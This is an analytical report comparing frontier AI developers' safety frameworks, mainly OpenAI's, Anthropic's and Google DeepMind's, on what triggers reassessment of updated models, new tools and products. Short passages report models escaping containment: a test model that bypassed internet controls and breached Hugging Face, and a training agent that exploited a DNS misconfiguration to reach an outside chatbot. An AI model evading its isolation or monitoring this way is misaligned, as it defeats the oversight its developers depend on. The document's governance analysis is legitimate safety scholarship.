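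When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. For example, they might no longer hold if the model gains the ability to run code, or if unvetted customers can turn off a filter. This record could make the rule much easier to apply, because a product team could compare its plans with the listed conditions and find out early whether it needs a new assessment. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the conditions, so outsiders can't count on being able to do the same.

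OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any of three exceptions applies. The first is that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update. This exception would apply even if OpenAI had weakened a safeguard or opened the model to many more people. The second is that OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids work on a report that will soon matter less, but customers may keep using the older model, and the release could be delayed. The third is that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code.

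The exceptions appear right after the six-monthly check and presumably apply only to it. If they also applied to the main trigger, OpenAI could learn of a serious incident and still skip the update because a new model was three weeks away.

Finally, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. It might do so when it releases an updated model or has any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These are the partial checks that section 3.2 lacks, and they would show whether an update had brought a surprising gain. But they are optional, since OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" conduct them.

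### Astra and the promised rewrite

Both frameworks mainly cover models that OpenAI deploys, but the company's most serious known incident of summer 2026 involved a model it had no plans to release. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, the model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Version 2 lets OpenAI assess a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but this is little help when the forecasts are wrong.

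On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

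Ahead of the rewrite, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The rule triggers monitoring rather than assessment, but it is a good example of how to design a trigger for assessment, because staff only need to know how capable the model is and whether it has tools. They don't have to predict whether a particular experiment will be dangerous.

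On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

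If a developer checks an updated model by rerunning an old public benchmark, the results could be contaminated in the same way. OpenAI ran the new benchmark on Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security specialists, rather than in the default configuration. Astra's Critical designation describes what it can do with the right tools and access, so an ordinary product built on it may be able to do less.

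Version 2 did not specify safeguards or security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had committed to halt further development until it had specified them. It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI described the new safeguards at some length and concluded that they reduced the risk sufficiently, but because it had not revised the framework, outsiders had no published Critical standard to judge them by.

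Later announcements suggest what a new version of the framework may contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on September 28, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify such practices. Under such a rule, further training would call for a new safety argument even if OpenAI did not plan to release the resulting model.

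OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

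An existing model enters new surroundings when it moves from research to internal deployment. In research, the model works in isolation. Once employees use it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before deploying the model internally, the company tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past Codex sessions to see how it would behave.

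Isolation can also fail without a deliberate change. On September 20, an agent in training found a misconfiguration in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

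The stage reviews don't obviously help with products built on a model that is already public. Astra had reached external deployment almost four weeks before OpenAI launched dots, so the launch did not move Astra to a new stage. A team planning a similar product today would still have to rely on section 3.2 and, in Europe, on the "materially undermined" test.

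## When Anthropic's policy calls for a new assessment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a new assessment when the company judges a model to be "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023. Under the first four, a fourfold increase on a scale called effective compute was enough to require new tests. Anthropic dropped the numerical threshold in February 2026.

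### Fourfold effective compute, or six months

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model just below the warning level in one test should not have become dangerous before the next.

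Anthropic also had a plan in case its testers missed something. If a model already in use turned out to reach the warning level, which a better scaffold could reveal, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. In its notes on the change, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The weak elicitation was probably the more serious lapse, though a poor test is much harder to prove than a missed date.

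The rule took its final form in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic would make a preliminary assessment of new and existing models, as needed, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute, measured with automated tests in areas relevant to the risks
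- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

If neither applied, the model needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic always compared a model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so small changes added up. Two updates that each raised effective compute 2.5 times would together raise it 6.25 times, so the second would need an assessment.

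### Whether a better scaffold counts

Consider a hypothetical company that follows version 2.2. It completes a comprehensive assessment of a model in January and launches an agent built on a new version in April. Additional pretraining has improved the model's results as much as 1.5 times the training computation would have. A new scaffold has improved them as much as a further threefold increase. Together, the gains come to

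1.5 × 3 = 4.5

This is above four, so the agent would need a comprehensive assessment, which the company should ideally finish within about a month. If the scaffold doesn't count, the gain is only 1.5, and the company can launch the agent without that assessment.

Two footnotes in version 2.2 support excluding the scaffold's effect from effective compute. One defines an increase in effective compute as an improvement in the performance of "a pretrained model", and the other lists agent scaffolding among the methods that fall under the six-month condition. Anthropic used calendar time for these methods because it didn't yet have a better way to estimate their effect. The April launch therefore needs no comprehensive assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders one. A launch in August would need one, however little the scaffold added. If the gain of 1.5 came from fine-tuning instead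 of pretraining, it wouldn't count as effective compute either under a strict reading.

Multiplying the two improvements also gives only a rough estimate, because it assumes they are independent. If the new training has taught the model to plan its work, a scaffold that plans for it will add less than before. If this overlap reduced the total by just over 11%, the total would fall below four.

One reasonable argument for leaving scaffolds out is that Anthropic's testers already had to consider the scaffolds a realistic attacker could use, and to forecast how much elicitation might improve before the next round. If they did this well in January, their conclusion already allowed for a threefold gain. Counting scaffolds would also have triggered the rule very often, as it would have with OpenAI's old doubling rule. The weakness of the six-month condition is that it ignores the size of a change,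 so it required an assessment after six months of trivial improvements but not after three months of dramatic ones.

### Risk Reports and the analyses between them

Anthropic had started to rely on judgement before it rewrote the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models hadn't crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and it didn't want to rely only on subjective assessments.

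In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two conditions with Risk Reports. A system card accompanies a model's release, while a Risk Report covers Anthropic's models together and explains what they can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

The current rules are in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. The report published on August 14 covers the period to July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a month a long delay at the current pace of AI development.

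Between these reports, Anthropic must publish an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The second is when it determines that a model used only by Anthropic could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analysed. In that case, it has 30 days to publish.

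Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". It gives no number or list of tests, and it doesn't explain how to treat a model that is much better at one dangerous task but no better overall.

The baseline has also changed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. Anthropic now compares it with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. The changelog lists a refinement of the off-cycle rule under version 3.3, in May. The newer wording avoids a second analysis of risks that Anthropic has already discussed, but it allows the baseline to rise with each release. If Anthropic released five models in a row, each slightly better than the last and each with its own published analysis, none might count as significantly more capable than the one before. The fifth could still be far more capable than any model in the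 last Risk Report. Version 3.0 would have required an off-cycle discussion once the total gain became significant.

### New products on an unchanged model

Anthropic can give a public model it has already analysed a browser, a terminal or a new scaffold without having to publish an off-cycle analysis, because an unchanged model can't be more capable than itself. Under version 2.2, the six-month condition would eventually have caught such changes. Under version 3.4, the next Risk Report covers them, since it must address Anthropic's "models and actions". But if a product launches just after a coverage date, the next report may not appear for about seven months. Anthropic must include evaluations of each model but doesn't promise to rerun them, so the results could be older than the product.

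The trigger fits poorly with the thresholds in section 1 of the policy, which describe dangerous "AI systems". For several of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers show that "product surfaces", the products through which people use a model, won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The misalignment threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. In an earlier risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described this danger in terms of the model's "affordances" within an organisation. New permissions could therefore bring an unchanged model to the misalignment threshold without triggering an analysis.

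Anthropic has a better rule for internal models. Any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research falls within the scope of a Risk Report, so a change of use can be enough to bring a model into scope. A similar rule for public products could cover, for example, the first product in which a model works unattended on customers' computers.

Another gap is that the risks Anthropic uses for the off-cycle comparison do not include cyberattacks, an obvious concern for an agent with a terminal. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without setting a formal threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations without explaining why.

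The distinction between models and products matters because launching a product on an already analysed model doesn't require an off-cycle analysis, even when the product affects the risk. For example, Anthropic releases the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which every Claude Enterprise customer can use. These customers benefit from the less restricted version without direct access to it, and whether this is safe depends largely on what Claude Security allows them to do.

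### Similar models and changed safeguards

A Risk Report has to assess every model within its scope, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and promises to justify each grouping. This can save a lot of repetition, but applying one model's results to another could hide a difference between them. Anthropic doesn't specify how similar two models must be. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The chapter is more than 60 pages long, and its section on all other models takes up about one page.

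Grouping models is easier to defend for capabilities than for safeguards. Anthropic published one system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. Tests of that model's capabilities can apply to both. But Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of those safeguards would reveal little about Mythos 5.

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. Temporary lapses also count as deviations from the description. Anthropic also promises "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. However, it doesn't have to do a new assessment before weakening a safeguard, so it can loosen a filter and explain the decision several months later.

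The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure. The August report showed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. Anthropic activated its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, so the filters were probably still off for these chats when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Regular reporting did reveal the problem, but only long after it began.

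### Why Anthropic abandoned the older structure

The rewrite changed much more than the timing of assessments. Earlier versions of the policy tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

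Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research institute, has judged the highest of its security levels for model weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

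Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

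These are serious arguments against fixed safeguards and promises to pause, but weaker ones against a fixed interval or threshold for reassessment. A company can retest its models every six months whatever its competitors do, and Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement why it dropped the fourfold and six-month conditions in particular.

### The critics' case

Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the commitment to pause. The commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause could have shown governments that the danger was serious. They expect a much weaker reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway.

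Williams and Freund also describe a loss of trust. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them, even though a footnote let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Other companies may now weaken their own promises without introducing anything like Risk Reports. If Anthropic believes that only collective action will work, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

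Their objection to self-reporting is the most relevant to reassessment. Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable, writes the analysis and chooses what to redact. External review is compulsory only if a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now also request an external review. Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its procedures roughly once a year. This check could confirm that Anthropic published an analysis after deciding one was due, but it would be less useful for detecting that Anthropic had wrongly decided none was needed, because it doesn't cover substantive outcomes.

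Williams and Freund still came to view the rewrite more favourably. They prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep, and they value the new information about internal models. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company may pause even where its specific commitments don't require it. The announcement concerned new models, so it doesn't obviously prevent the company from adding tools to existing ones. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2.

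### The framework for California

Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's AI transparency law. It announced the framework on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's summary lists cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats alongside chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and loss of control. A new agent's hacking ability could therefore matter under this framework even if the agent doesn't require an off-cycle analysis under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

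The summary of Anthropic's framework describes tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities but gives no rule for reassessing a modified model, though the full framework may be more specific. The summary mentions "substantially modified" models only in a proposal for federal legislation that would require developers to update those models' system cards. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic therefore can't rely on its voluntary policy alone when it decides what to publish about a change to a model.

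## When Google DeepMind's and other developers' frameworks call for one

Google DeepMind does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. It assesses a later version again only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The rule is in section 1.3.2 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on April 17. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses the thresholds in version 3.1.

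Google calls the full test a critical capability assessment. Its testers run "early warning evaluations" aimed at specific threats and compare the results with two sets of thresholds. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could, without safeguards, lead to severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. So far, the tracked levels cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models stealthy enough that they might undermine human control.

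### How Google judges a later version

After a round of post-training, Google does a smaller check to see whether the new version needs a full assessment. Staff consider the version's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or sound) and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

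Google therefore plans to measure an update before deciding whether it matters, which OpenAI's section 3.2 doesn't require. But general benchmarks can miss a gain in one area. On September 2, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash with a version geared towards cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A version like that could score about the same as the ordinary one on general benchmarks but be much better at finding software flaws. A light cybersecurity test would probably reveal the difference, but Google only says it "may" run one.

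Whether a capability gain undermines Google's reasons for accepting a model's risk depends on where the model already stands relative to the thresholds. If it is far below all of them, Google accepts the risk because the model can't contribute much to severe harm, which may still be true after a large improvement in coding. If it is just below a threshold, even a small improvement could undermine that reason. If it has already crossed one, Google's reasons depend on safeguards, so Google has to consider whether those safeguards would still work on a more capable version.

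Section 1.3.2 doesn't call for a new assessment when Google only loosens a safeguard. Google may update its residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, based on what it learns from monitoring a released model, but it doesn't promise to do so before it weakens a filter.

### The last assessed checkpoint

Google compares a new version with the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that had a critical capability assessment, so the gains from a series of small updates add up until they call for a full assessment, as under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The light tests don't reset the baseline, so Google can't keep postponing the full assessment by running a light test after each update.

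The glossary repeats the comparison with the last assessed checkpoint, but is slightly less clear because its example of a material increase is a version that reaches a critical level "the previous version of the model had not reached". The cumulative reading still seems right, because Google states it in both the main text and the glossary.

The fixed baseline matters more because Google defines a model broadly, counting two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same foundational training run. Google could therefore improve a model greatly through post-training and still treat the result as a later version, which doesn't automatically need a full assessment.

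Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. This margin, like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, has to be larger than the capability gain allowed between assessments. Google does not publish a number for the margin or the gain, but it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is faster than expected.

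### New tools and new products

Section 1.3.2 doesn't list tools, scaffolds or products as triggers. If Google connects an existing model to a browser, it hasn't created a new version or finished a training run, so it has no obvious reason to do even the smaller check. Teaching a model to process sound would count as a change of modality, but attaching a separate speech program to it probably wouldn't.

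Google relies on testing in advance instead. Its testers try to use suitable scaffolding, computing time and other additions, so that their results also cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model". But Google doesn't promise to compare the finished product with what the testers assumed. Readers who want to do so can start with the elicitation sections of the Gemini 4 Argon report.

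Testing a model alone may not be enough to tell whether it has reached Google's lower critical level for AI research. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google expects this acceleration to come from models integrated with workflows rather than from a model alone, so better workflows could bring an unchanged model to the threshold. Google may notice this, since it also uses information about its own research progress to judge this risk, but the rule for later versions wouldn't apply.

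A new product may still need a review of its safeguards. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google allows external deployments only after a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account the scope of the deployment among other factors. Because the review is meant to judge the particular deployment that Google proposes, a new agent built on a released model should count as an external deployment. A product team could argue otherwise, since the glossary defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google".

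Google has a clearer rule for its own use of models. If a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, staff need a similar review before using it for high-risk purposes, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. A change to such a purpose requires the review even if the model is the same.

### Low-risk releases and who decides

Google may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers. The responsible governance body must first find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. The exemption is reasonable because it treats the model as if it had reached a threshold and relies on the small number of users to limit the risk. Google doesn't specify how many testers are too many or what happens when it opens such a model to everyone,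 though the exemption would make little sense unless the full assessment were then required.

In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions but calls the governance section thin. They object that Google doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

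A Russian technology site reported in August that Google would move 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models out of DeepMind in September and into the unit that handles public policy and relations with governments (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). The move doesn't change the rule, but deciding whether a gain "could" undermine Google's reasons takes judgement, so it matters whom the people making that decision report to.

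### What changed from versions 2.0 and 3.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had no separate test for later versions of a model. The company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The framework didn't define "regularly" or specify what would count as an exceptional increase. It named some of the bodies that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council.

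Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced a test for when later versions of a model needed a further risk assessment. Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require one. Google explained that such a change might have undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it made this an additional condition.

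Suppose an update makes a model much better at translation. Under version 3.0, Google would have had to do a further risk assessment. Under version 3.1, it can decide that better translation doesn't affect its reasons, and then no further assessment is needed. The difference may be smaller in practice, because version 3.0 also let Google skip any step for which the previous assessment was still appropriate. Even so, the newer rule gives the company more discretion to decide that it doesn't need an assessment. In its change log, Google mentions only "more detail" on the risk management process.

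Version 3.0 required further assessments only until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 also removed this limit, so the rule now applies when Google updates an older model that customers still use.

### Twelve frameworks compared

METR's December 2025 comparison is the most convenient place to read the frameworks side by side, but by the end of April 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all published newer versions than the ones METR quoted.

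The newest versions include Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (June 30, 2026). The table's rows for Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic are based on METR's extracts, as are the entries on timing and decision-makers for Microsoft and xAI. Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, and Magic develops AI for writing code.

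| Developer | Unit of assessment | Trigger for updates | Trigger for new tools or features | Fixed interval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Model version | Material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | None; tests likely systems in advance | None | Unnamed governance body |
| Meta | Model within a planned deployment | Much more computation, a crossed threshold, or a material gain in a risk area | Tools, scaffolds or modalities that materially increase relevant capabilities | None | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
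| Microsoft | Model | Check before deployment | Covered by the regular check | Six months | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | Model | Major update that could meaningfully enhance "underlying capabilities" | None named | None | Senior leadership |
| xAI | Model behaviours | None found by METR | None found by METR | None found by METR | "Risk owners" for each risk |
| NVIDIA | Model, its intended use and its autonomy | None found by METR | None found by METR | None found by METR | Separate risk management teams |
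| Cohere | Model or product | None found by METR | Left partly to customers | None found by METR | Chief Scientist |
| Naver | AI system | Sixfold increase in performance | None named | Three months | Board or its risk management committee |
| G42 | Model | Preliminary tests that can't rule out a dangerous ability | None named | None | Frontier AI Governance Board |
| Magic | Model | Coding score above a set level | None named | Quarterly report to the board | Leadership and board |
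| OpenAI | Deployment | "Unexpectedly significant" gain in capability | Significant change in deployment conditions, or an agent that advances the frontier | None for tests; six-monthly decision on updating reports | Safety Advisory Group, on scope |
| Anthropic | Model | "Significantly more capable" than models already analysed | None for a public model | Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic, with outside review in limited cases |

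Amazon's rule is to re-evaluate a deployed model before a major update that could enhance its "underlying" capabilities. That clearly covers further training, but the word "underlying" might exclude adding a browser or a better scaffold, since this changes what people can do with the model more than it changes the model itself.

### Meta's list of tools and its presumption

Meta has the clearest rule for new tools. When it releases an existing model with significant changes that materially increase capabilities in a risk area, it publishes a preparedness report covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for release. Its examples of such changes include code execution, agent scaffolding, tools for biological analysis, and new inputs or outputs such as speech and robotics control. Meta added these criteria in the second version of its framework. A team about to connect a model to a terminal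 can find that change on Meta's list but not in Google's framework.

Under another of Meta's triggers, a significant update needs a report if it substantially increases computation over the total used for the last version that had a report. Small training runs therefore add up, much as small gains do at Google. Meta doesn't name a similar baseline for tools and scaffolds, so it could judge a series of modest additions separately and find none of them material.

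Section 3.3.1 makes an exception to this rule for modifications that Meta considers non-material. Meta presumes that the modified model has the same risk threshold as the original. The modified model must have at least equivalent safeguards, but it needs no new report. The exception applies even to fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools that increase capabilities in a risk area. Whether a modified model needs a new report therefore depends on what counts as "material", which Meta doesn't define.

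Meta's cybersecurity test illustrates the difficulty. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category gets the lowest risk rating, and Meta doesn't need to test it on realistic attacks. If a model scores 70% in its best category and a better scaffold later raises that score to 80%, Meta must test it on realistic attacks, provisionally rate it as high risk, and hold back the deployment until those tests are complete. But if Meta has already classed the scaffold as non-material, it can presume that the old rating still applies and never discover the new score.

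The presumption is safer when the original tests were demanding. For a product or an interface offered to developers, Meta tests the model with additional scaffolding and relevant tools, and gives agents a generous token budget. The presumption is weak if a new product uses a tool that the testers never tried. The effect of a new scaffold is also hard to predict, so Meta would be wise to rerun the simple challenges before calling a new scaffold non-material.

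In at least one case, Meta tested a system change instead of relying on the presumption. Muse Spark Contemplating is built on the Muse Spark model and coordinates several agents while it works on an answer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers all three of Meta's risk areas and concludes that the risk thresholds are the same as for Muse Spark. The presumption would have led to the same conclusion, but Meta could be confident of it only after testing.

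Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, assesses a later version and concludes that without safeguards the model might reach the high threshold in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological risks. Meta released the model after finding that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework's rule for a model at the high threshold was originally "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations", so a new assessment is more likely to lead to extra safeguards than to a cancelled launch.

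Meta and Google also differ in how they treat small trials. Meta does a preliminary assessment before it tries a model on a small percentage of its users, if that model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a risk area than earlier ones. Google's exemption is for small groups of trusted testers. The difference is sensible, since nobody has vetted the users in a random trial.

Meta promises to update a preparedness report promptly when circumstances materially alter its previous risk assessment. Its examples are a major incident and a deployment with more affordances, such as the release of a model's weights. This commitment is useful because it covers changes that make a model's capabilities easier to misuse without increasing them.

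### Microsoft's calendar and Naver's multiple

Microsoft avoids some of these arguments by testing on a schedule. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during and after pre-training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. The repeated check is meant to capture improvements from fine-tuning and tooling. Any model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which testers may connect it to whichever tools make it perform best.

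Staff don't have to decide whether a new tool is material, because the next check is due anyway. But if Microsoft gave a model a powerful new tool the day after a check, it could wait almost six months before testing the combination, unless the launch also counted as a deployment. Six months is a long time given how often developers now release updates. Meta, for example, had reached Muse Spark 1.3 by September 2, eight weeks after its report on version 1.1.

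Microsoft's framework applies only to highly capable models and leaves the rest to the company's broader AI governance programme, which may suit new products better. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a revised internal standard with separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. A new application can therefore have its own requirements even if it runs on an old model, though these aren't necessarily tests for catastrophic risks.

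Naver aims to evaluate AI systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. This covers both gradual improvement and sudden jumps, and the interval is half as long as Microsoft's. But a sixfold increase in performance is hard to interpret, since a model that already solves 30% of a set of tasks can't solve six times as many. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator, which is easier to measure but likely to miss a better scaffold. A new tool would probably not be assessed until the next quarterly evaluation.

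Magic and G42 use benchmark scores. Magic promised to add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy once a model passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. This condition is easy to check, but it works only once, so it gives no guidance on later changes to a model that has already passed. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. A small developer could make this comparison for every update with few resources, but its reliability depends on the tools used.

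### Frameworks without a rule on timing

METR found no commitments in xAI's, NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks on when or how often to run evaluations. These companies may still test their updates, but an outsider can't use the framework versions METR examined to argue that a particular change required testing.

The newest version of xAI's framework concentrates on how models behave. It sorts behaviours into abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; concerning propensities, such as deceiving users; and capabilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses. The framework that METR examined also set numerical conditions for deploying a system, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. After any change, staff could rerun the questions in the new product and compare the result with the limit, which would be a convenient partial check.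 In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI planned to keep reviewing the framework as capabilities and uses evolved, but revising the document is not the same as retesting a model.

NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, its intended use and its level of autonomy. Turning a chatbot into an agent that works unattended would change at least the intended use and autonomy, even if the weights stayed the same. NVIDIA therefore has a good basis for deciding that a new product needs a new assessment, but no stated rule requires it to check.

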